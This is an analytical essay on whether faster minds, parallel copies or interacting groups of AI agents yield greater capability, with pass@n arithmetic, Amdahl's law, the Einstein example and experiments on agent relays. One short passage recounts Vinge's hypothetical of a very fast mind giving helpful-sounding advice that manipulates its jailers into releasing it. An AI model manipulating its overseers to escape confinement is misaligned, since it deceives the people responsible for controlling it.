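# Speed, Copies or Interaction: Can a Group of Minds Do What No Faster Mind Could?

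## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A group has collective intelligence when it solves problems better than its members would working separately. Social scientists have studied it for about a century in committees, firms and research teams, and developers now also build groups of AI systems. Some writers who try to forecast AI think a large population of AI systems is only a faster or more parallel version of a single one, while others think that different minds, by exchanging ideas, produce abilities that none of them has.

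Suppose a researcher has one year to solve a hard problem. Three arrangements would each supply a thousand researcher-years of thinking before the deadline. Her mind could run a thousand times faster than normal, so that a year of her experience lasts a little under nine hours. A thousand exact copies of her could work for the year in separate rooms and hand in their answers on the last day. Or a thousand different researchers could work on the problem together, reading one another's drafts and correcting mistakes as they go. The fast researcher can use in her nine-hundredth year of experience what she learned in her first, while no copy gets further than one person can in a year. The colleagues also have only a year each, and whether they get further than the copies depends on what they pass to one another.

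The fast researcher is a case of speed-up, in which the same mind does the same thinking in less time. The separate rooms hold parallel copies, many instances of one mind that work at once and exchange nothing until someone collects their answers. Interaction means that members of a group change one another's work through what they exchange before the answer is final. The thousand colleagues interact, but they also have cognitive diversity, which means differences in knowledge, representation or method. Two different people may have very little of it if they share the same training and habits of thought. So if the colleagues beat the copies, the comparison doesn't show whether the talking or the differences explain their advantage. Finding out would also require looking at copies who talk and at different researchers who never meet.

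Forecasters care about this question because the population of AI systems may become very large. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), calculates that if recent trends in computing continue for ten more years, then for every AI instance that can run today, it could be possible to run more instances than there are people. The report also lists large collectives of AI systems as one of four possible routes to artificial superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large human organisations. Any estimate of when superintelligence will arrive therefore depends partly on what a population can do that its members cannot.

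### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguished three forms of superintelligence in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

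Speed is the easiest of these to picture. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, that runs at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain. Such a mind would finish a book within seconds, and a doctoral thesis would take it about half a day. Quality is harder to picture, and Bostrom explains it by analogy. A quality superintelligence would compare to people roughly as people compare to other animals, and could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

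Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, wrote in her summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, that a collective superintelligence can be improved either by adding more intellects or by organising them better. Adding members who never communicate yields more attempts at the same problem, while organising them changes what each member works on and knows while working. Bostrom's definition of the collective form does not distinguish between the two, because it sets a threshold only for the system's total performance. That threshold also depends on the period used for comparison. Bostrom wrote that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, and since the Pleistocene humanity has grown in number and expanded its means of communication.

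Companies show the same mixture. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, argues that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. Of Bostrom's three forms, collective superintelligence fits them best, although he reserves that term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any human group today. A company can still do mental work far beyond any one person if the work splits into many pieces small enough for one person. The article's examples are designing a whole smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of shops. Selling the coffee mostly takes thousands of people doing the same job, and they hardly need to know of one another. But the parts of a phone have to fit together, so the battery designers and the case designers have to change each other's plans.

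A reader's comment under the AISafety.info article distinguishes "parallel" from "collective" superintelligence, which Bostrom's definition does not. In the commenter's terms, parallel superintelligence is many instances of the same intelligence working side by side. If the instances cannot communicate, it has to rely on random differences between their decisions. Collective superintelligence adds an organisation of the work that each one does. The commenter also saw no reason why clever enough organisation of human-level minds could not match a deeper mind, or even a faster one. The commenter offers little argument for this conjecture, but the distinction is useful even if the conjecture is false.

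### Votes, pass@n and equal budgets

These comparisons can be run with AI systems but are hard to run with people, who cannot be copied. The members of an AI group are usually agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent as a large general-purpose model inside a loop that plans, calls tools such as a search engine, updates a memory and checks the outcome. A single chatbot reply or a fixed script does not count as an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), another survey, explains that an agent revises its behaviour as its observations change.

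Suppose ten agents answer the same multiple-choice question without communicating. Five choose A, three choose B, two choose C, and B is right. A majority vote takes the most common answer among independent attempts, so it returns A, which is wrong. Pass@n is the probability that at least one of n independent attempts is correct. These ten attempts count as a success under that measure because three agents chose B.

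If an agent gets a question right with probability p, then n independent agents all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so pass@n for that question is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3, four attempts give 0.76 and ten give 0.97. Pass@n for a set of questions is the average over the set. If p is 0.6 on half of the questions and zero on the other half, a single attempt still scores 0.3 on average, but ten attempts score only about 0.5, and further attempts cannot raise the score above that. The gain is smaller because the errors are correlated, meaning that different minds or copies tend to fail on the same questions.

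Pass@n does not provide a way to choose an answer, because picking a right answer out of the n requires some way of knowing that it is right. It is useful as an upper limit on accuracy. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. A rule that commits to one of n independent answers can be right only if at least one of them is right, so its accuracy cannot exceed pass@n. This holds whether the rule takes a vote, weights the answers by confidence, or relies on a judge who reads all the reasoning before deciding.

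The comparison also requires an equal budget, meaning that the group and the independent agents it is measured against use the same amount of computation. Agents that talk to one another generate more text than agents that do not, and the extra computation could have gone to more independent attempts. He and colleagues measure computation in tokens, the word fragments that a model generates. They divide the group's total by the average number of tokens one independent agent generates, which gives the number of independent agents to compare with the group. In one of their experiments, a two-round debate among four agents used as many tokens as nearly nine agents working alone, so the four should be compared with nearly nine independent agents. This method counts the tokens agents write but not those they read, which somewhat favours groups whose members read a great deal, and it ignores elapsed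 time.

A group passes the strict test of interaction if its accuracy exceeds pass@n at the same budget. Selecting among independent answers cannot exceed pass@n, so if a group passes, some of its correct answers must come from what its members exchanged.

The test is hard to pass partly because exchange between agents takes time and computation and loses information. Coordination cost is the time or computation that a group spends communicating and waiting instead of working. Handoff loss is the information that disappears when one agent summarises its work for another. For example, an agent that reads a colleague's half-page digest of forty documents cannot recover a sentence that the digest left out.

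### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

People who argue about whether groups can do something qualitatively new often mean different things by the phrase. It has at least these readings:

- (a) The result is out of reach of a single member in the time available.
- (b) The group is right more often than any selection among independent answers at equal budget. This is the strict test of interaction.
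- (c) The result is out of reach of any single member however long it works, even if that member has all the information that the group had.

A group can meet the weakest of these, (a), without any interaction. Suppose a researcher has a one per cent chance of solving a puzzle in a day, and a solution is easy to check once found. If a thousand isolated copies of her try the puzzle, the chance that at least one solves it that day is above 99.99 per cent. The copies can then do in a day what she almost certainly could not, which satisfies (a). They fail (b) because it requires a success rate above pass@1000, and theirs is exactly pass@1000.

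A group can meet both (a) and (b) and still fail (c). He and colleagues built DocSweep, a set of 128 questions that each require combining facts from several documents. Each agent may take only twelve actions, too few to open all the relevant documents. In the best arrangement, three agents divided up the documents and posted digests of what they found, and a fourth combined the digests. This group answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly, while pass@n at the same budget was about 17 per cent. If the twelve actions count as the deadline, the group meets (a), and its margin over pass@n easily meets (b). It fails (c) because He and colleagues included a question only if a single reader who opened every relevant document could answer it. They also kept only questions that a lone agent under the limit nearly always failed. The size of the gap therefore reflects how they chose the questions,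 and we should not expect the same gap on ordinary work.

The readings also call for different kinds of evidence. We can settle (a) by measuring time and (b) by counting right answers and tokens. Only a theoretical argument can establish a claim of type (c), because no experiment gives a lone agent unlimited time. However, one long run in which a single member succeeds would refute such a claim.

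### What each side asserts

Both sides accept that a group can meet a deadline that one member could not. Those who see a population as a faster or more parallel single mind think this supports their view, since a mind that was fast enough would meet the same deadline. They can add that some deadlines are too short for any group. AISafety.info observes, for example, that no number of people working together will program an operating system in one minute.

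Believers in interaction and sceptics disagree more sharply about the strict test. Believers expect groups to pass it, because one member's remark can lead another to an answer that neither would have reached alone. Sceptics suspect that most of the apparent benefit comes from extra attempts. Similarly, He and colleagues start from the complaint that a plain vote over independent answers already explains most of the gain that evaluations credit to teams. A sceptic can also accept that a group passes when its members start with different facts, as long as everyone agrees that it passes because it moved information to where someone could use it, which a single mind with all the facts would not need to do. A believer will reply that outside the laboratory nobody has all the facts.

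The sceptics make their boldest claim about reading (c). Grace suggests in *Superintelligence 5* that a speed intelligence could equal or beat a comparable collective one at every task. She raises a possible exception, that groups often contain diverse knowledge and approaches, but answers that a single fast system could take up varied approaches at different times. Her suggestion is compatible with Bostrom's view that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually lead to the others.

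Among those who put interaction first, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) state the position most broadly in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as those that came with language and writing, created new social units of thought rather than upgrading individual brains. They expect more powerful AI to come from "composing richer social systems" rather than from one colossal mind. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who keeps grain accounts without understanding what the accounts do for the economy, and they write that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

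The example is good evidence for (a), since no scribe could have run the whole administration alone in the time available. It does not settle (c), because a scribe with a thousand years and every tablet in front of him might have worked out what the accounts were for. The forecast by Evans and colleagues does not depend on (c). If groups are merely cheaper or quicker, AI could still develop through societies of agents, even if one mind could in principle have done it all.

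They also report that single reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, produce arguments among several distinct perspectives within that chain, and that this accounts for part of their advantage on hard problems. If so, interaction matters a great deal but does not require separate minds, and a sceptic could take the finding as support for the view that one mind is enough.

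## What greater speed and more copies can each do

A faster mind can take more steps of thought before a deadline, each building on the last. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about how much this and other advantages would matter for AI. They published their exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), along with Yudkowsky's report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which describes time as "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed someone to have discovered electricity already.

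A neuron fires roughly a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence, even if billions of neurons work on each step. Yudkowsky estimates that a computer processor from 2013 could run about 10¹⁴ steps in sequence in a day. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, their conversation would be only about 10¹² remarks long. The comparison favors the processor, since one of its steps may be a single multiplication, but it shows that a mind could think in much longer chains of steps than people do.

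Thinking faster doesn't shorten the time a mind spends waiting. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, and high-energy physicists for someone to build an accelerator. Mathematicians need almost nothing from outside. He thinks most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which would make no sense if the instruments were the scarce resource. That is a fair inference about researchers at their present speed, but if they thought a thousand times faster, instruments would become the scarce resource almost everywhere. Yudkowsky accepts that something like this could happen to a fast AI, but expects the AI to extract more from existing data and to work on building faster instruments.

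### Vinge's dog

Faster thinking may also fail because the mind being sped up is too limited. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be better in some deeper way. Even the weak kind could do a great deal. Vinge argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually find helpful-sounding advice that led them to set him free.

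In 1998 Hanson collected replies to Vinge's essay in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One contributor, Max More, agreed with Vinge that a very fast dog still could not play chess. He had doubts about fast humans, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He added that ordinary people could match one fast thinker by dividing the research among themselves, though this holds only for research that can be divided.

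Hanson questioned whether such comparisons tell us anything about minds above the human level. Vinge had also compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and so can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. On this view, the dog's thousand years are wasted because the dog is below a threshold that humans have already crossed. Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, argued that people can work like general-purpose computers and so, with enough time and data, could understand anything a superior mind could. Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view, but kept his intuition.

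Yudkowsky later gave a reason to distrust the argument from general-purpose computers. Some people never manage to understand linear algebra. Such a person, if immortal and never bored, could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann, who understood it very well, by following simple rules on an endless paper tape. The person would still not understand linear algebra, because the understanding would be on the tape. An immortal mouse could in principle do the same. A mind's ability to carry out any computation eventually is therefore little evidence of what it can grasp.

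The dog example shows that more time doesn't help some minds with some problems, but not which unsolved problems are like that for people. A person with a thousand years would spend some of them studying, and might gain abilities she lacked at the start.

### What copies add

Copies face the same limit, which we can calculate because pass@n for independent copies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each copy succeeds with probability p = 0.01, then 100 copies all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so pass@100 is about 63 per cent. With 459 copies it reaches 99 per cent. But if p is zero, pass@n is zero for any number of copies.

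Failures alone can never prove that p is zero. If each of a hundred copies has a one per cent chance of success, all of them will fail more than a third of the time. We need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a one per cent chance with 95 per cent confidence. In general, n failures in a row rule out only values of p above roughly 3/n at that confidence level.

The attempts also have to differ. If exact copies start in the same state, receive the same inputs and have no randomness in their thinking, they will all write the same answer, so a thousand of them amount to one attempt.

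One fast mind could make the n attempts in succession instead. If its chance of success stayed at p each time, it would do exactly as well as the copies, but its chance changes if it remembers its failures. Suppose it starts at one per cent and learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt. Its chance of succeeding within twenty attempts is then about 90 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for twenty copies at one per cent each. Fresh copies would be the better choice if the mind's chance fell over time. A mind that becomes attached to a bad idea may do worse on its twentieth attempt than on its first, and Vinge guessed that a mind which was merely fast would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

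In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. She expects a person at ten times normal speed to find it ten times sooner, and ten people searching separately to find it only a bit sooner than one. She notes that how much sooner depends on luck. If everyone needs the same ten minutes, adding nine people saves no time. If the search is pure trial and error, so that someone who has looked for an hour is no closer than someone who has just begun, the first of ten people to find the fact takes on average a tenth as long as one person searching alone, so ten copies are as good as a tenfold speedup.

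Someone still has to find the right answer among those the copies produce. With p at 0.01, a hundred copies produce on average one right answer and ninety-nine wrong ones, so picking one at random is no better than asking a single copy. This hardly matters for a password or a computer-checkable proof, because a machine can test every candidate. Most questions have no such test, and an imperfect test soon becomes inadequate as right answers get rarer, so more copies can make up for a small p only if the test improves too. Suppose a reviewer accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers at p = 0.01, the reviewer accepts about 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about one time in six. If p is one in 10,000, the reviewer accepts about 500 wrong answers for every right one.

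### Dividing one task

Copies can also split a task into parts instead of each attempting the whole. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that this can save. Let f be the fraction of the work that can be divided, and let N workers share it equally. If the whole job takes one worker one unit of time, N workers need (1 − f) for the part that cannot be divided and f/N for the rest, so they finish faster by a factor of

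1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

With f at 0.9 and 1,000 workers, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 of the time one worker would need, so it goes 9.9 times faster. A hundred workers would make it 9.2 times faster, and no number of workers can make it ten times faster. The formula also leaves out the time workers spend coordinating, so real groups do worse.

The same arithmetic applies to speed, except that only the waiting stays fixed. A project might take one researcher ten months: six of thinking that can be divided among copies, three of thinking that has to happen in order, and one of waiting for an instrument. A thousand copies would shorten only the first six months and finish in just over four months, while a researcher a thousand times faster would shorten all nine months of thinking and finish in just over one.

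Yudkowsky sees signs of such an undivided part in industry. He points out that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to release new generations of chips twice as fast, which suggests that the company expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones. He also thinks science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, though he blames much of that on how people organise research and expects AI systems to waste less effort.

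### Yudkowsky and Hanson on adding up minds

In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky argued that making a brain larger and wiring in the new part gives a very different return from letting two brains of fixed size talk to each other. A billion squirrels could not compete with one human, he said, and neither could four chimpanzees, even though a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

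The chimpanzee example is better evidence that a difference in quality can defeat numbers than it is evidence about size, because Yudkowsky himself writes in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" that most of the difference between the species is almost certainly in how the brains work. He also uses a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against a team that anyone could join over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and strong young players coordinated the discussion. By Yudkowsky's account, the team played far better than its best member could have, but it still lost after 62 moves. He concedes that few of the voters were masters, but his point is that none of them could analyse a position and then copy the resulting state of mind into a hundred others. AI systems might be able to do that, and could certainly copy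 their best player's skills to all the others.

Hanson replied that humans overtook chimpanzees mainly because they could accumulate insights through culture. Language made culture precise enough to pass on. Because culture brings only minor benefits below some level of support, a modest difference between two species could grow into an enormous one without any great improvement in brain design. He said chimpanzees don't do even simple jobs because few animals accept orders. He also argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements by many people, and that future superintelligences will owe their abilities mainly to how much they know and how much computing power they have.

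Yudkowsky answers in his report that culture and individual ability depend on each other. He thinks that even if a device could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He is surely right about chimpanzees, but his larger claim is that further thresholds of the same kind lie above the human level, and for that he can only point to abilities humans lack, such as rewriting their own minds. Hanson's argument doesn't support the case for parallel copies. The small improvements he describes accumulate because people pass them on, and copies in separate rooms don't pass anything on.

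### Ten thousand average physicists

AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably fail to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because Einstein "was thinking on a qualitatively higher level". The physicists in this example collaborate, so the claim covers interaction as well as copies. But it doesn't establish why they would fail, and the possible reasons have different remedies.

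| Reason for failure | Would more speed help? | Would more copies help? |
|---|---|---|
| No average physicist could ever have the idea (p = 0) | No, unless long study changes p | No |
| Each has a tiny chance of having it | Yes, through repeated attempts | Yes, once n is around 1/p |
| Someone has it, but nobody recognises that it is right | Only if more thought can supply the missing test | No |
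| The discovery needs a long chain of dependent steps | Yes | No |

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) comes close to claiming that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have zero chance of making some discoveries. Deduction works out what follows from accepted assumptions and induction generalises from repeated cases, but the paper argues that some discoveries require giving up the existing rules and finding new axioms. It cites similar work by Zahavy, who uses general relativity to argue that language models lack the bodily experience that gives physical language its meaning. Even if Zahavy is right about language models, the argument doesn't rule out discoveries by physicists, because they have bodies. Ordinary physicists, unlike Vinge's dog, can also learn general relativity once someone explains it. Since their minds can hold the idea, it is more plausible that they have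 a tiny chance of inventing it than no chance.

The result depends heavily on how small each physicist's chance of success is. If it were one in 10,000, ten thousand independent attempts would produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time. If it were one in a million, they would do so about one per cent of the time. Nobody knows the actual chance, and AISafety.info's "probably" is compatible with either a very small chance or none.

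Einstein's notes suggest that recognising the answer was a large part of the difficulty. *Genesis of general relativity* (2012) describes the notebook he kept in Zurich in the winter of 1912–13, in which he wrote down and then discarded a simplified version of an equation very like the one he published in November 1915. According to *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913* (2019), he told the mathematician David Hilbert that finding equations of the right general form had been easy, but that he had struggled to see that a closely related candidate, which he had also rejected, agreed with Newton's theory in the cases where Newton's theory works. Historians still disagree about exactly why he rejected it. But if Einstein could write down nearly the right equation and reject it, ten thousand physicists might well have done the same, and extra copies would have produced more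 candidates without making the right one easier to recognise.

*The Coherence Principle* (2026) considers scoring new theories by how well they fit principles that experiments have already confirmed. General relativity would have scored very badly by the principles of 1900 but well by those of 1915. One strong test of the theory needed no new observation. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and the finished theory accounted for the drift exactly. A fast physicist could have made that calculation at a desk. But even a fast mind would have had to wait for an eclipse to test the prediction that the sun bends starlight, which astronomers confirmed in 1919.

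The chain of steps was also long. Einstein needed special relativity before he could look for a theory of gravity that agreed with it, and he needed a kind of geometry that he did not know well. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) recounts that in the summer of 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help, and Grossmann supplied the mathematical object from which Einstein built his candidate equations. Ten thousand copies of Einstein working separately that summer would all have lacked the same mathematics, and each would have needed the same months to learn it. A faster Einstein could have learned it from books in an afternoon. The real Einstein had a colleague's help, so his success is an imperfect example of what a single mind does unaided.

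AI developers could also copy their best system rather than an average physicist, so the p that matters is the best system's. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a test, proposed by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, that could help measure it. Developers would train a system without general relativity, give it only what physicists knew by 1911, and see whether it arrives at Einstein's principles. Ten thousand failures would show only that its chance per attempt is probably below about three in 10,000. We might learn more from the drafts, which would show whether the system had written down the right equations and then discarded them.

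## Whether one mind can do alone whatever a group can

Einstein learned geometry from Marcel Grossmann that he could have learned from books if he had been faster. Sceptics about interaction argue more generally that a single mind, if it were fast enough, could work out for itself anything another member brings to a group. If they are right, a group is only a way to get a large amount of thinking done by a deadline.

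### One mind playing every part

Katja Grace argues in *Superintelligence 5* that groups have three disadvantages. A group needs work that can be split into parts and done at the same time. It uses more resources to communicate between those parts than a single mind does, and it cannot finish any one part sooner than a member could. A fast mind has none of these problems, which suggests to Grace that it can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well.

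The three disadvantages of groups don't quite show that one mind can do alone whatever a group can, because a group could have all three and still reach answers that none of its members would. Grace's exception for varied knowledge and approaches describes one way this could happen. Her answer is that one fast system could vary its approach over time, which points to a better argument, that a fast enough mind could play every member of the group in turn.

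Suppose a chemist, a statistician and an engineer work on a problem for thirty days and exchange notes every evening. A mind three times as fast could spend a third of each day thinking as the chemist and writing the chemist's note, then do the same for the other two. Every evening it would give each character the others' notes. After thirty days it would have written the same ninety notes as the group and reached the same answer, apart from differences due to chance. To replace a thousand people, it would have to be a thousand times as fast, and faster still to make up for the time it spends switching between them.

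The argument has five premises:

- What a member contributes depends only on what she knows, how she thinks, and what she has seen and heard.
- The single mind can think in each member's way and has each member's knowledge.
- It receives everything that any member sees.
- It can keep the parts separate, so that as the engineer it knows only what the engineer would know.
- It is fast enough to play all the parts before the deadline.

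If all five hold, the conclusion follows. The sceptic can assume the required speed. Receiving everything is harder when the members are in different places, since a mind in one city doesn't see what ten people in ten cities see until they send it reports. Keeping the parts separate is hard for people, because someone who has spent the morning building an argument can't read it in the afternoon as a stranger would. Software can keep them completely separate by saving the state of one program and loading another.

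The argument depends mostly on the premise that one mind can think in every member's way. Universal computation seems to support this premise. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, then one large computer could run the chemist, the statistician and the engineer by giving each a few thousandths of a second in turn, as an ordinary computer does with dozens of programs.

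But simulating a group is different from being a faster member of it. Yudkowsky's immortal simulates von Neumann on a paper tape without ever understanding linear algebra, and a computer that runs three colleagues is not a faster version of any of them. A faster chemist would still think like a chemist. To take the statistician's role, she would have to learn statistics, including a statistician's habits of suspicion. Perhaps she could learn all of it, but then she could replace the group because of what she had learned, and speed would only have given her the time to learn it.

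Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach helps to separate these claims. A system's direct reach covers the tasks it can do itself, and its indirect reach adds those it could get done by first creating another system to do them. In his view, the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. For example, a collective superintelligence with a job that can't be divided among its members could design a fast mind and give it the job.

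The argument about playing every part goes further than Bostrom did, because it places everything a group can do within a fast mind's direct reach. Indirect reach can't settle whether that is true. It doesn't account for how long it takes to build other minds, which is what a forecaster wants to know, and only minds that can build other minds have it, so Vinge's very fast dog has hardly any.

The sceptics are right that a fast mind with the right abilities could imitate a slow group, but a slow group can't imitate a fast mind when each step has to wait for the one before.

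### What happens if the notes stop

Suppose the fast mind plays all three parts but stops passing the notes. Each character works alone for thirty days, and the mind produces three independent answers, as three people in separate rooms would. If the original group was right more often than pass@3 allows, that advantage disappears, so the notes must have contributed to it, even though one mind wrote and read them all.

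The argument shows that several bodies are unnecessary, but not that interaction contributes nothing. Someone who thinks interaction matters can accept every premise and reply that the fast mind succeeded by running a group inside itself. The number of bodies matters if the question is whether a company needs many employees, but anyone asking how a system reaches its answers will care about the interaction, even when it happens inside one mind.

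The sceptic can also argue that a mind holding all three people's knowledge at once might not need to play parts or write notes to itself. It could consider everything together and find the answer more directly, without losing information in passing it from one character to another.

### Two proofs that one decision maker is enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give this idea a mathematical form. Let C be everything a single agent has in front of it, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that members of a team write after reading C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the writers had only C to work from, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

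I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

For example, a parcel might be equally likely to be in any of four buildings, two on each of two streets. A file that names the street and the building contains two bits of information about the parcel's location. A message that gives only the street contains one bit, and anyone who picks a building from the message alone will be right half the time.

The same holds for error rates, and Tran and Kiela prove it with a small version of the argument about playing every part. For any team that decides from M, the single agent can read C, write the team's message itself and apply the team's decision rule, so it will be wrong exactly as often as the team. Since it may also use any other rule, its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

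Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a broader result about any network in which agents pass work forward without loops. An agent may read material that all of them share, messages from earlier agents, and sometimes new information from outside, such as a database record or a program's output. If nothing new comes in from outside, no such network can do better on average than one ideal decision maker who sees the same material.

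Ao and colleagues also calculate how much worse the network does. When errors are measured on the usual logarithmic scale, the difference is I(Y; H | M), the information the original material H gives about the answer Y beyond what the message M gives. This is the exact handoff loss, which is one bit in the parcel example. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) adds a separate limit for networks that give only answers they can certify.

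These results count against a common design in which copies of one model act as planner, worker, critic and reviewer while reading the same documents. Ao and colleagues argue that such roles mostly reorganise the same evidence. They gave a planner short reports on eight scheduling problems, and it decided five correctly. A reviewer who saw only those reports also got five right, while a reviewer who could open the full records got all eight. Eight problems is a very small sample, but the planner's decisions were already the best possible from the reports, so discussing the reports further could not have helped on average. A lone planner could have opened the records too, so the gain came from new information and did not require a group.

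Both proofs leave out the effort of thinking. The statement of a mathematical conjecture already determines whether it is true, so an ideal reasoner could settle it just by reading it, while mathematicians may work on it for a century. A colleague's hint might save them ten years, but it has no value by the proofs' measure because it contains no information that the statement lacked. The proofs show that dividing up the evidence cannot create information, but people mostly hope their colleagues will help them work out what the evidence implies.

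### What a long context costs

Tran and Kiela also explicitly assume that their single agent has "perfect context utilization", which means that it makes full use of its context (the text a model can draw on while it generates an answer), however long that is. Language models have not done this. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite tests by Modarressi and colleagues in which eleven of thirteen models scored less than half as high on texts of 32,000 tokens as on short ones.

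Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a chain of agents that divided each question into steps. The questions required several facts in sequence, and both systems had the same allowance of tokens for thinking. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right 41.8 per cent of the time on average and the chain 37.9 per cent. In a further test with one of the models, they replaced part of the text with random tokens. The single agent stayed ahead when 30 per cent was replaced, but the chain was clearly better at 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences never put the chain ahead. Few real documents are as corrupted as those on which the chain did better, so the result is weak evidence that a chain would do better in ordinary work.

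Their error analysis is more of a problem for the sceptic. An agent that really played the whole team in turn would lose to the team only by chance. In a test of 1,175 questions with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent alone was right on 124 and the chain alone was right on 72. On those 72, the right answer appeared in the single agent's reasoning only 12.5 per cent of the time, against 41.7 per cent for the chain. The proof guarantees that the single agent could have copied the chain's reasoning, but not that it would.

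Anchan and Sen turned the failed assumption into something they could measure. In their model a task has L steps and fails if any step fails. Let ε(c) be the chance that a step fails when the context is c tokens long, and let g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)), which allows us to add up the risks of successive steps. The context starts at c₀ tokens and grows by k tokens with each step. A single agent keeps all of it, so it faces the risk g(c₀ + kt) at step t. In a relay, each agent does one step and leaves a note of s tokens for the next. Its context stays short, but each handoff costs an amount h in lost information. The relay does better when

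Σ [g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)] > (L − 1)h

where the sum runs from t = 2 to L. The left side is the total cost of carrying a long context, and the right side is the total handoff loss. If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, the left side is zero and the single agent never loses, which agrees with the two proofs. If g rises in a straight line with slope λ, the relay wins once L exceeds 2(h + λs)/(λk).

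The running example is a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens. With notes of 300 tokens, λ at 0.000005 and h at 0.02, the formula gives 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a relay longer ones. Passing the work on after every transaction also wastes information. The best number of transactions per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five here.

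Anchan and Sen then tested the model on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The agent had to keep a running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees and other entries. Some entries referred only by number to a transaction up to twelve places earlier, so an agent that lost track of recent transactions would get those entries wrong. The single agent worked in one growing conversation. In the relay, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the amounts still on hold and the last twelve transactions.

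Anchan and Sen first measured how context length affects failure. The single agent failed on 2.7 per cent of steps when its context was under 2,000 tokens and on 71 per cent when it was above 36,000. To measure handoff loss, they had an agent process twelve transactions, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a fresh agent that had only the note. Leaving out fees, the fresh agent failed on 2.0 per cent of steps and the continuing one on 5.2 per cent, so the shorter context helped more than relying on the note hurt. After correcting for context length, they put the handoff loss at 0.036, which lowers the chance of success by about 3.5 per cent per handoff. With only a hundred ledgers, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

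From these figures they calculated that the relay should overtake the single agent at a depth of ten transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The table compares their predictions with the results on 100 ledgers of each length. A ledger counts as a success if the agents got every transaction except the fees right and every note carried the balance forward unchanged. They left out the fees because a fee is a percentage of the balance, so one early mistake makes every later fee wrong.

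| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Relay, predicted | Relay, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

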